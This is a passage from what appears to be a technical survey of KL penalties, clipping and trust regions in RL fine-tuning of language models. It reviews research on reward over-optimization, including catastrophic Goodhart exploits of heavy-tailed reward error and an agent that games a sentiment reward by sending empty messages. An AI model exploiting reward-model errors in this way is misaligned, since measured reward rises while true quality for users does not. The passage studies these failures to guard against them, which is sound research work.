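$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2\mid x)} = e^{\Delta r/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

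where $\Delta r$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. A reward difference of $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e$, so it counts as one nat of evidence. A response that starts out a million times rarer than another is 13.8 nats behind, and a reward advantage of $13.8\beta$ makes up the difference.

A limit on the exact KL divergence does rule some policies out. To raise the probability of a behaviour from $p$ to $q$, a policy must spend at least

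$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats, and making the behaviour certain costs $-\log p$. The table gives the highest probability that each KL budget allows for one prompt.

| Probability under the reference policy | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 52% |

Ten nats spread over a long response sounds small, but it is enough for the policy to show one-in-a-billion behaviour about half the time.

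### The square-root law

Near the reference policy, reward is linear in a small step and KL divergence is quadratic, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for $\pi_\star$ also gives the constant. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. When $\beta$ is large, the reward gain is about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ leaves

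$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe the Anthropic runs that followed this pattern. The lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel. The expansion requires the reward to have a nonzero slope at the initial policy, which they expected because that policy had not yet been optimized for the reward. They took the straight lines as a sign that the policy had stayed in the region of small changes for most of training.

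That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a straight line may mean only that rewards are roughly normal. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, multiplying the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its spread, and the square-root law holds exactly at every distance. Bai and colleagues noted that the curves resemble those of rejection sampling, which draws many responses and keeps the best.

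For other rewards, the derivation fails once higher-order terms matter. For example, if a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time, then $\sigma = 0.3$. The formula above gives the smallest KL divergence needed to reach each success rate.

| Success rate | KL divergence | Gain predicted by the law | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
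| 50% | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Approaching 100% | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The actual gain first exceeds the prediction and then stops growing, because no success rate can exceed 100%. At 10 nats, the law predicts an impossible gain of 1.34. Bai and colleagues also conjectured that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL divergence. This example contradicts that conjecture if the line takes its slope from the start of training.

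The law also describes only measured reward. In the same experiments, a second preference model trained on held-out comparisons agreed with the first early in training but gave lower scores later.

### When a little KL buys a lot of false reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where the measured reward is the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$. Their result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

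With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can score as high as it likes at almost no KL cost. The construction picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving relative probabilities unchanged on each side of the threshold. Those responses are worth at least $t$ each, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

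The table compares two reference policies with $c = 10$. For the first, the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and for the second it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 10.0 |

Average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, and its whole gain comes from the remaining responses. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is near zero. Measured reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being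 a good measure when it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy can't be used in the heavy-tailed case because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. A language model with a finite context window also has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and the theorem can hold only approximately. The theorem doesn't apply at all when the reward comes from a checker that outputs 0 or 1.

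Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal-looking scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find jailbreaks. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise average reward by less than 0.03. That gain is small for so much divergence compared with those in the table, though a stronger search might find a better string.

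Light tails alone aren't enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as $\beta$ shrinks if quality is unbounded, both parts of the reward are light-tailed, and the error is independent of quality. Yet researchers have repeatedly seen quality fall under optimization, so in practice the error probably depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a little dependence is enough to remove the gain. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, because a large error is far more likely than equally large quality. As selection favors higher and higher scores, the average quality of the selected responses approaches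 0, the same as with no selection.

A controller that holds KL divergence at a target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments, would not obviously help with heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy at its KL limit could still raise measured reward by making its exploits more extreme, and could stay within the limit by giving up some ordinary quality. They consider this likely in a toy model but do not prove it.

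### When the reference policy is only a prediction

The second impossibility argument concerns the reference policy instead of the reward. In language models, the reference policy usually comes from predicting human text, so a policy can be close to it without being close to the humans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example. If trusted people never take some action, and a model of them gives it a probability of 0.001, then a policy that copies the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training a predictor makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small, which puts almost no limit on what the model does outside the range of what the people do.

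Their main theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which combines the predictions of every program that could explain its data, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every program that fits the past, there is another that agrees with it up to this event and then switches to maximizing reward. The data so far fit both programs equally well, so if the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

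A policy that makes the switch therefore has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about $\Delta$ bits over its whole future. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, the total is at most about 21 nats, whether the policy takes a hundred actions or a million. The length $\Delta$ depends on how hard it is to describe the reward, the new event and one number about the predictor's past accuracy, but not on how the humans would have behaved.

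More training data could raise the safe KL limit only extremely slowly. The simplest event yet to come gets harder to describe as the predictor's history grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The argument assumes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, an agent able to find a near-optimal policy, and a reward that is harmful when nearly maximized. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without chat training. The agent played a teacher and Mixtral a student in a written conversation, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The network's design held the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They had first tried an ordinary fixed penalty, but it was either too weak to matter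 once the agent found a good strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything.

The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, because these tended to draw empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral also predicted empty turns, so continuing them added little to the KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

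This supports the claim that a policy can incur most of the KL penalty when it starts a simple habit and little for continuing it. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general, since silence happened to be both simple and reward-maximizing. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent for at least as large a share of the time, although its KL divergence per token was lower. A training log can therefore show a low KL divergence per token even when behaviour has changed completely after the first few tokens.

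Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, this minimum is never above the people's probability, so a KL limit relative to the cautious policy is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. The guarantee holds with high probability, but nobody has a practical way to compute such a policy, and the requests for help would interrupt training.

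### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

Another option is to change the divergence. Total variation distance would be worse than KL because it penalizes moving 1% of the probability to a common response as much as moving it to one the reference policy never gives. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

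The chi-squared divergence goes the other way and charges more for rarity than KL does. With $u$ again the policy-to-reference ratio,

$$\chi^2(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[u] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages $\log u$ over the policy's samples, while chi-squared averages $u$ itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that $u$ is the right quantity for a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

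$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[u]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor is the average ratio, so a limit on chi-squared also limits how wrong the reward can be about the new policy. The second is the error on the kind of data the reward model has seen, which more data can reduce. KL divergence gives no comparable bound. In the heavy-tail table, chi-squared is about 100,000 in the first row, where the KL divergence is only 0.15, and about 100 million in the last row. The same inequality rules out the heavy-tail construction whenever the reward has a finite variance, since the gain in measured reward can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

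With a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the best policy has the ratio $u = 1 + (r-\mu)/\beta$, where $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and any negative $u$ is set to zero. The ratio grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The table uses the earlier case where one response earns 1 and all others earn 0, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Probability in the reference policy | Best policy, KL | Best policy, chi-squared |
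|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 0.688 | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.000011 |

At the same $\beta$, the chi-squared penalty also limits how probable the response in the top row becomes, even though that response may be good. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises its probability to 100%, while the one-in-a-million response reaches only 0.01%. The penalty can therefore separate uncommon responses from extremely rare ones more sharply than KL, but it also keeps good answers rare if the reference policy almost never produces them.

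Huang and colleagues built this into DPO by replacing the log-ratio in its loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the amount of data needed to match any policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for standard methods it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also show that adding a supervised loss to DPO, another common fix, doesn't provide this guarantee for realistic models.

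All of this applies to learning from a fixed set of comparisons. In a long online run, the ratio itself would be a problem, because a whole-response log-ratio of 10 means a ratio of about 22,000, and a log-ratio of 50 means about $5\times10^{21}$. A few samples would dominate any estimate of the penalty, and a limit strict enough to matter would rule out the drift that long runs normally produce.

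### Why training can settle on one kind of answer

The best policy under a KL-regularized objective can be undesirable even when the reward is entirely correct. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the odds formula to show that, in common settings, this policy has very little variety.

If two good answers are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, makes the better one $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. Both results follow from the same formula, but the worse answer's probability in this example is at most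 about $10^{-43}$, which is effectively zero.

The formula also shows how much reward noise matters. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that without regularization, a tiny change in reward can flip the best policy from one answer to another, and that an entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward. A KL penalty does the same, but at $\beta = 0.001$, overscoring an answer by 0.01 still multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

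If the rewards are equal, as when a correctness checker accepts both answers, the reward factor is 1 and the two answers keep their original odds whatever the value of $\beta$. A valid method that the reference policy uses a thousand times less often than another stays a thousand times rarer. When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 1 starts about 6.7 times rarer than one with a reward of 0.75, and becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ falls below 0.132.

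They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. This is more collapse than the theorem predicts, since at the optimum the odds between 1 and 2 would have stayed the same as in the starting model, and no run would have settled on 2.

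Dymetman offers an explanation for the difference. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy under a 0-or-1 reward approaches the reference policy with wrong answers removed and correct ones kept in their original proportions, which preserves variety. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution, whereas it can easily learn to repeat one correct answer. In Dymetman's demonstration, a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the policy chooses each token based only on the previous one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy produces the same one of the nine correct sequences 97% of the time. A policy that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed, because the early gradient pushed so strongly toward correctness. So the objective accounts for part of the loss of variety, and the network and optimizer account for the rest.

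*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues train directly toward the reference policy with wrong answers removed, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing reverse KL with other divergences.

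GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. To the reward of each answer above a quality threshold, they add $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between a common good answer's reference probability and its own. This bonus cancels the penalty for rarity, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many runs then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the method produced more distinct kinds of answer than GRPO and scored higher on a reward model not used in training.

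But this property is undesirable when the scorer is flawed, because an exploit that clears the threshold receives the same bonus as an unusual but legitimate answer. At the optimum, the exploit is exactly as likely as the most common good answer. The method therefore loses the protection that the KL penalty still provided against very rare behaviour.

### What a reference reset changes

Suppose each phase of training reaches its optimum before the next reference reset. Starting from the initial model $\pi_0$, the first phase ends at $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second starts from there and ends at $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $n$ phases,

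$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the best policy for a single phase with the coefficient $\beta/n$. Ten phases at $\beta = 0.1$ end exactly where one phase at 0.01 would. If two responses differ in reward by $\beta$, each phase multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e \approx 2.7$, and ten phases multiply them by about 22,000.

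At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the one-in-a-million response with a reward of 1 rises to 2% after the first phase and 99.8% after the second, so a single reset removes nearly all the protection that the exact penalty gave.

When the reference model is reset between phases, logs may not show how far the policy has moved from the initial model, because trainers usually plot the KL divergence from the current reference. If rewards are normally distributed, that divergence is the same at the end of every phase, while the divergence from the initial model grows with the square of the number of phases. A run that logs 5 nats at the end of each of ten phases would end 500 nats from the initial model.

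In practice, phases often stop before reaching their optimum, which slows the accumulation but doesn't limit it. With very frequent resets, $\beta$ acts somewhat like a step size, determining how fast the policy moves, while the end point depends on the reward and on when training stops.

In return, each reset brings every ratio back to 1, so k3 and the quadratic formula can stay accurate in a run of any length if the phases between resets are short.

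Resets also make accidental losses permanent. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40% and training noise moves them to 95% and 5%, a fixed reference policy keeps pulling them back toward 60% and 40%. After a reset, the penalty pulls them toward 95% and 5% instead. A narrow reference policy can also make training unstable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that KL penalties and gradients exploded as the reference policy's variance approached zero.

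A reset also doesn't update the reward model, which is still based on comparisons between older responses. Bai and colleagues updated their reward model by collecting new human comparisons of their best policies' outputs and retraining the model with them. They then trained a new policy against it. When the datasets were the same size, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained with the newer comparisons to one trained without them.

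A trainer can also keep both anchors, with a penalty of strength $\beta_1$ toward the recent copy and a weaker one of strength $\beta_0$ toward the initial model. If $\pi_n \propto \pi_0\,e^{\lambda_n r}$, the next phase ends with

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \frac{\beta_1\lambda_n + 1}{\beta_1+\beta_0},$$

which converges to $1/\beta_0$ instead of growing forever. With $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_0 = 0.01$, the run can never go further than a single phase at $\beta = 0.01$. The weaker penalty has to work at a distance, though, so it needs the exact gradient, and the trainer must keep the initial model available for the whole run.

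## Experiments on clipping over extended training

Clipping removes the incentive to push an importance ratio beyond a limit, but in experiments the ratios often go far beyond it. This may do little harm while a small learning rate keeps the average update small. In long runs on simulated games, however, clipping was least effective when the policy network was breaking down, and in one language-model test, training was less stable with clipping than without it. Newer restraints have kept training stable where clipping failed, but many of those runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

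### Ratios outside the clip range

Doubts about clipping began with simulated robots. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, followed up a 2018 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that PPO's ratios don't stay inside the clip range. With an upper limit of 1.2, they saw ratios above 4 on almost every task. They also worked out when this happens. A small step moves a clipped ratio further out whenever

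$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}},\, \nabla_\theta \rho_t \big\rangle\, A_t > 0,$$

which means that the update for the whole batch points partly in the direction the clipped sample was pushing. The condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum can add to the problem because they keep applying earlier gradients.

Even when an action's probability ratio is exactly 1, the policy may have changed a lot. Suppose the rollout policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new policy gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first action's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence, averaged over the rollout policy's choices, is infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore built a version of PPO that reverses the gradient once the KL divergence passes a limit. This version learned faster and scored higher than ordinary PPO on several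 benchmark tasks.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained agents to control a simulated humanoid. PPO's largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clip limit, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed small compared with the 0.07 that TRPO allowed. Clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step on a batch, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective.

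Engstrom and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that kept the clipping but dropped nine implementation details, such as reward scaling and learning-rate decay. Its KL divergence per update tended to rise throughout training, whereas in standard PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. The same details accounted for most of PPO's reward advantage over TRPO.

*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports a test of PPO without clipping. With a small learning rate, the mean KL divergence between successive policies still stayed low on all eight robot tasks. A stable run with clipping is therefore weak evidence that clipping caused the stability.

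### When the network's features collapse

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (*No Representation, No Trust*, 2024) studied what goes wrong later in training. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games for 100 million frames each and on four simulated robots for 5 million, with a constant learning rate. They also varied the number of passes over each batch, because more passes tend to make problems appear sooner.

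The main measure was the *feature rank* of the policy network. The network's last hidden layer turns each game state into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer computes action probabilities from them. Feature rank is the smallest number of independent directions that account for 99% of the features' variation. At a rank of 1, the features of all states lie almost on a single line, so the output layer can barely distinguish the states.

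The signals going into the last hidden layer's neurons grew in every task. Feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of neuron). Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. It collapsed earlier with extra passes over the data, but also collapsed with fewer passes when training went on long enough.

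In a collapsed network, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive. The policy then chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every game state. Its entropy was high, which could be mistaken for healthy exploration in a training log.

Clipping failed most badly around the collapse. Some ratios fall below the lower clip limit in any run, but the average of those ratios dropped much further below it once the feature rank reached single digits. At high ranks, this average showed no significant relationship with feature rank.

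Moalla and colleagues explain this with a network that has only one working feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the same action has probability 0.5 and a positive advantage in both. With a clip range of 0.2, each state's own updates stop raising the action's probability once it reaches 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. State $y$ reaches 0.6 first, but updates for $x$ keep changing the weights that both states share. By the time $x$ reaches 0.6, the odds in $y$ are $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to 1, a probability of 0.69 and a ratio of 1.38. In a network with many working features, updates for different states interfere less, because they mostly change different combinations of weights.

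The collapsed agents did not recover. To measure how well a network could still learn, Moalla and colleagues copied it at different points in training, gave each copy a fresh optimizer, and trained it to imitate a randomly initialized network. The remaining error rose sharply for copies taken around the collapse. By then the ratios had returned to the clip range, but only because the policy had almost stopped changing, so the clipping statistics were misleading too.

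Their remedy, proximal feature optimization (PFO), adds a penalty on changes to the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big\|\phi_\theta(s) - \phi_{\text{rollout}}(s)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of signals going into the last hidden layer's neurons in state $s$. The penalty applies to these signals instead of the neurons' outputs because an inactive neuron passes no gradient back. Moalla and colleagues did not tune the coefficient, but only matched it to the rough size of the PPO objective. PFO raised the feature rank and brought the most extreme ratios closer to the clip limits. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, two games where ordinary PPO had collapsed, no run with PFO did.

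Other changes helped less reliably. Resetting the optimizer's running averages after each batch raised the rank on Atari but did not prevent collapse. Sharing hidden layers between the policy and value networks helped in games with frequent rewards, but in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank collapsed completely. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too.

This is good evidence that features and clipping fail together, but PFO changes both at once, so its success doesn't show which fails first. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim mainly to the period around collapse. They also reproduced the collapse with a second, widely used codebase, which makes a bug unlikely.

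It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. The networks were small and lacked normalization layers, which most language models have and which limit how large the signals inside a network can grow. But language models also share parameters between contexts, so updates can interfere there too. Like clipping, PFO starts over with each batch and does not limit total drift.

### Masking whole responses

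Language-model training also has a numerical mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients. Li and colleagues tested trust region masking under this mismatch. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with no prior fine-tuning, on math problems and evaluated it on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school contest. They tracked the mismatch by comparing the average log-probability per token that the two programs gave to each response.

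Clipping the importance ratios widened this gap and lowered the score, compared with leaving them unclipped. Masking kept the gap small and the score kept improving, whether the limit was 0.05 nats for the worst token or 0.001 for the average over the response. Doubling either limit on its own made training fail, but applying both doubled limits together worked.

For 4,096 tokens, the $T^{3/2}$ bound falls to 1 at a limit of 3 in a million. The limit that worked, 0.05, is roughly 17,000 times larger. The choice of limit still mattered in practice, since 0.1 failed. Masking probably helps by keeping the occasional extreme ratio from dominating a gradient step.

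### Which probabilities to measure from

Experiments by Qi and colleagues help separate numerical mismatch from ordinary policy change. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 math problems that the initial model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the change in probability directly and reached almost perfect training scores. Two methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very small learning rate, as the mismatch between the two programs grew.

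A PPO-like method that calculated its ratios from recomputed probabilities, which hide the mismatch, also collapsed. To isolate the effect of this choice, Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, which had been stable, and it collapsed too.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked updates only for tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This was enough, even though such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not work, nor did keeping it at 0.5 but measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities. Most of the damage therefore came from a few updates that kept lowering the probability of tokens that had been likely.

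In larger tests with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than the alternatives and stayed stable in settings where some of them collapsed. It also raised reward-model scores faster than GRPO in two RLHF experiments. A model from one of these experiments won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of chat responses, which is some evidence that the faster rise in score was not only faster over-optimization.

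### A revision with a puzzling threshold

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, criticize DPPO for cutting off the gradient abruptly and never pulling a token back once it has passed the limit. The critique is partly a self-correction, since four of the six authors had also worked on DPPO. Their alternative, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), multiplies each token's gradient by

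$$w = 1 \mp \frac{|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{rollout}}|}{\delta},$$

where the probabilities are those of the sampled token. The sign is minus if the update would move the token's probability further from its rollout value and plus if it would move it back. When the probability has moved by $\delta$, an outward update has zero weight, and beyond that it reverses.

The experiments compared the methods in six settings, two of which used 8-bit numbers, which tend to increase the mismatch. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six. GRPO and another ratio-based method were often unstable, especially with 8-bit numbers. Training with no restraint did well in some settings, but in three its accuracy dropped during training, including from 0.25 to 0.17 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The best threshold for DPPO varied between settings. It was 0.15 for a 30-billion-parameter model at normal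 precision and 0.6 when the same model used 8-bit numbers throughout. In that 8-bit setting, DPPO did about as well as DRPO.

The explanation for DRPO's success is doubtful, though, because Yao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 12.5. A probability can't move by more than 1, so $w$ stays between 0.92 and 1.08. By this formula, DRPO never reverses an update and hardly weakens one, which makes it nearly the same as the unrestrained method that deteriorated in three settings. Perhaps 12.5 is the penalty's multiplier, $1/(2\delta)$, which would put $\delta$ at 0.04, but the paper describes it as the threshold. If it is the threshold, the results can't support the claim that DRPO works because it pulls tokens back.

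### Loosening the limit on rare tokens

BandPO tries to fix the opposite fault of clipping, which is that it limits rare tokens too tightly. Li and colleagues (not the team behind trust region masking) derived each token's limits from a KL radius, usually 0.05 in their experiments. At that radius, a token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.19, compared with 0.096 under a clip of 0.2. A token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.78, while the clip would let it fall to 0.72.

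The table gives average scores, in percent, on three math contests, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Steps | GRPO | GRPO with upper limit raised to 1.28 | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 800 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 800 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 500 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 500 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

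BandPO outscores GRPO by a fairly large margin, but its lead over the version with a raised limit depends on the radius. On the 3B model, BandPO scored 20.4 with a radius of 0.03 and 20.3 with a radius of 0.10, slightly below the 20.5 of the raised-limit version.

Ordinary clipping appears to have narrowed the model's choices during training. On the 3B model, entropy settled at about 0.02 with GRPO and 0.2 with BandPO. During GRPO's first 50 steps, up to 60% of all clipping came from the upper limit acting on tokens with probability below 0.2, so the clip was blocking increases in the probability of rare but successful tokens. BandPO reduced this kind of clipping almost to zero without reducing the total amount. Ordinary GRPO also collapsed around step 340 in repeated runs with the 1.5B model.

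### Separating the causes

These failures could come from numerical mismatch, stale data or the distance the policy has travelled, and each cause needs a different remedy. The evidence is clearest for mismatch. Qi and colleagues changed only the probabilities from which they measured the limit, and this determined whether training collapsed. Yao and colleagues' 8-bit tests also support mismatch as a cause, since they changed the precision but kept the model and the problems the same.

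The effect of stale data is harder to isolate. When Moalla and colleagues reused each batch more often, they saw earlier collapses, but the extra passes also meant more gradient steps per frame. Reuse can't be the only cause of instability, because Zhang and colleagues' runs with a single update per batch also drifted far and then collapsed. The loss of variety under GRPO has a different cause, the unequal way that clipping treats rare and common tokens.

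Moalla and colleagues' imitation test comes closest to isolating the effect of long training. It used a fresh optimizer and fixed targets, which rules out leftover momentum and old data, so later copies of the network learned worse because their weights were damaged. Distance from the initial model may not be the cause, though, because a network could move a long way and still keep its features varied.

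A similar test on a language model could restart training from a late checkpoint with a fresh optimizer, one update per batch, and identical arithmetic in both programs. This would rule out stale data and mismatch between the programs as causes of instability. If the late checkpoint still became unstable when an early one did not, the likely cause would be a change in the weights during the earlier training.

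### What short runs can show

Yao and colleagues' main runs lasted 110 to 800 steps, except on the set of 1,460 problems, where training lasted 3,000 steps. If each of those steps used a full batch of 64 problems, the model saw every problem about 130 times. When all the answers to a problem are correct, their advantages are zero, so a model that has solved nearly every problem gets very little training signal. The 3,000 steps are a useful test of numerical stability, but they probably produced less drift than the same number of steps on new problems would have.

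A method that is stable in a short run may still become unstable later. The 1.5B GRPO run that collapsed around step 340 would have looked stable in a 300-step test. A short test can also favour the wrong method. In another experiment by Qi and colleagues, removing only the lower clip limit for rare tokens made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits for those tokens worked better in the end.

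Even a failure that is equally likely at every step is easy to miss in short runs. If the chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 per step, three runs of 300 steps would all survive about 41% of the time, but a single run of 3,000 steps would survive only 5% of the time. A failure that builds up slowly, like the loss of feature rank, is even easier to miss because it is very unlikely to occur in the early steps.

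Some problems may also be more severe in small models than in large ones. In the BandPO tests, tightening the radius from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered the 3B model's score by about 7% and the 7B model's by less than 3%, so a large model may not need the careful tuning that a small one does.

Short runs are more informative when the trainer also tracks the quantities that changed before or during these collapses: feature rank, the mismatch between the two programs, and the share of updates to tokens whose probability has already fallen sharply. If the mismatch is still growing at step 500, a steady reward curve is weak evidence that training will still be stable at step 5,000.

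## Experiments on penalties toward a reference model

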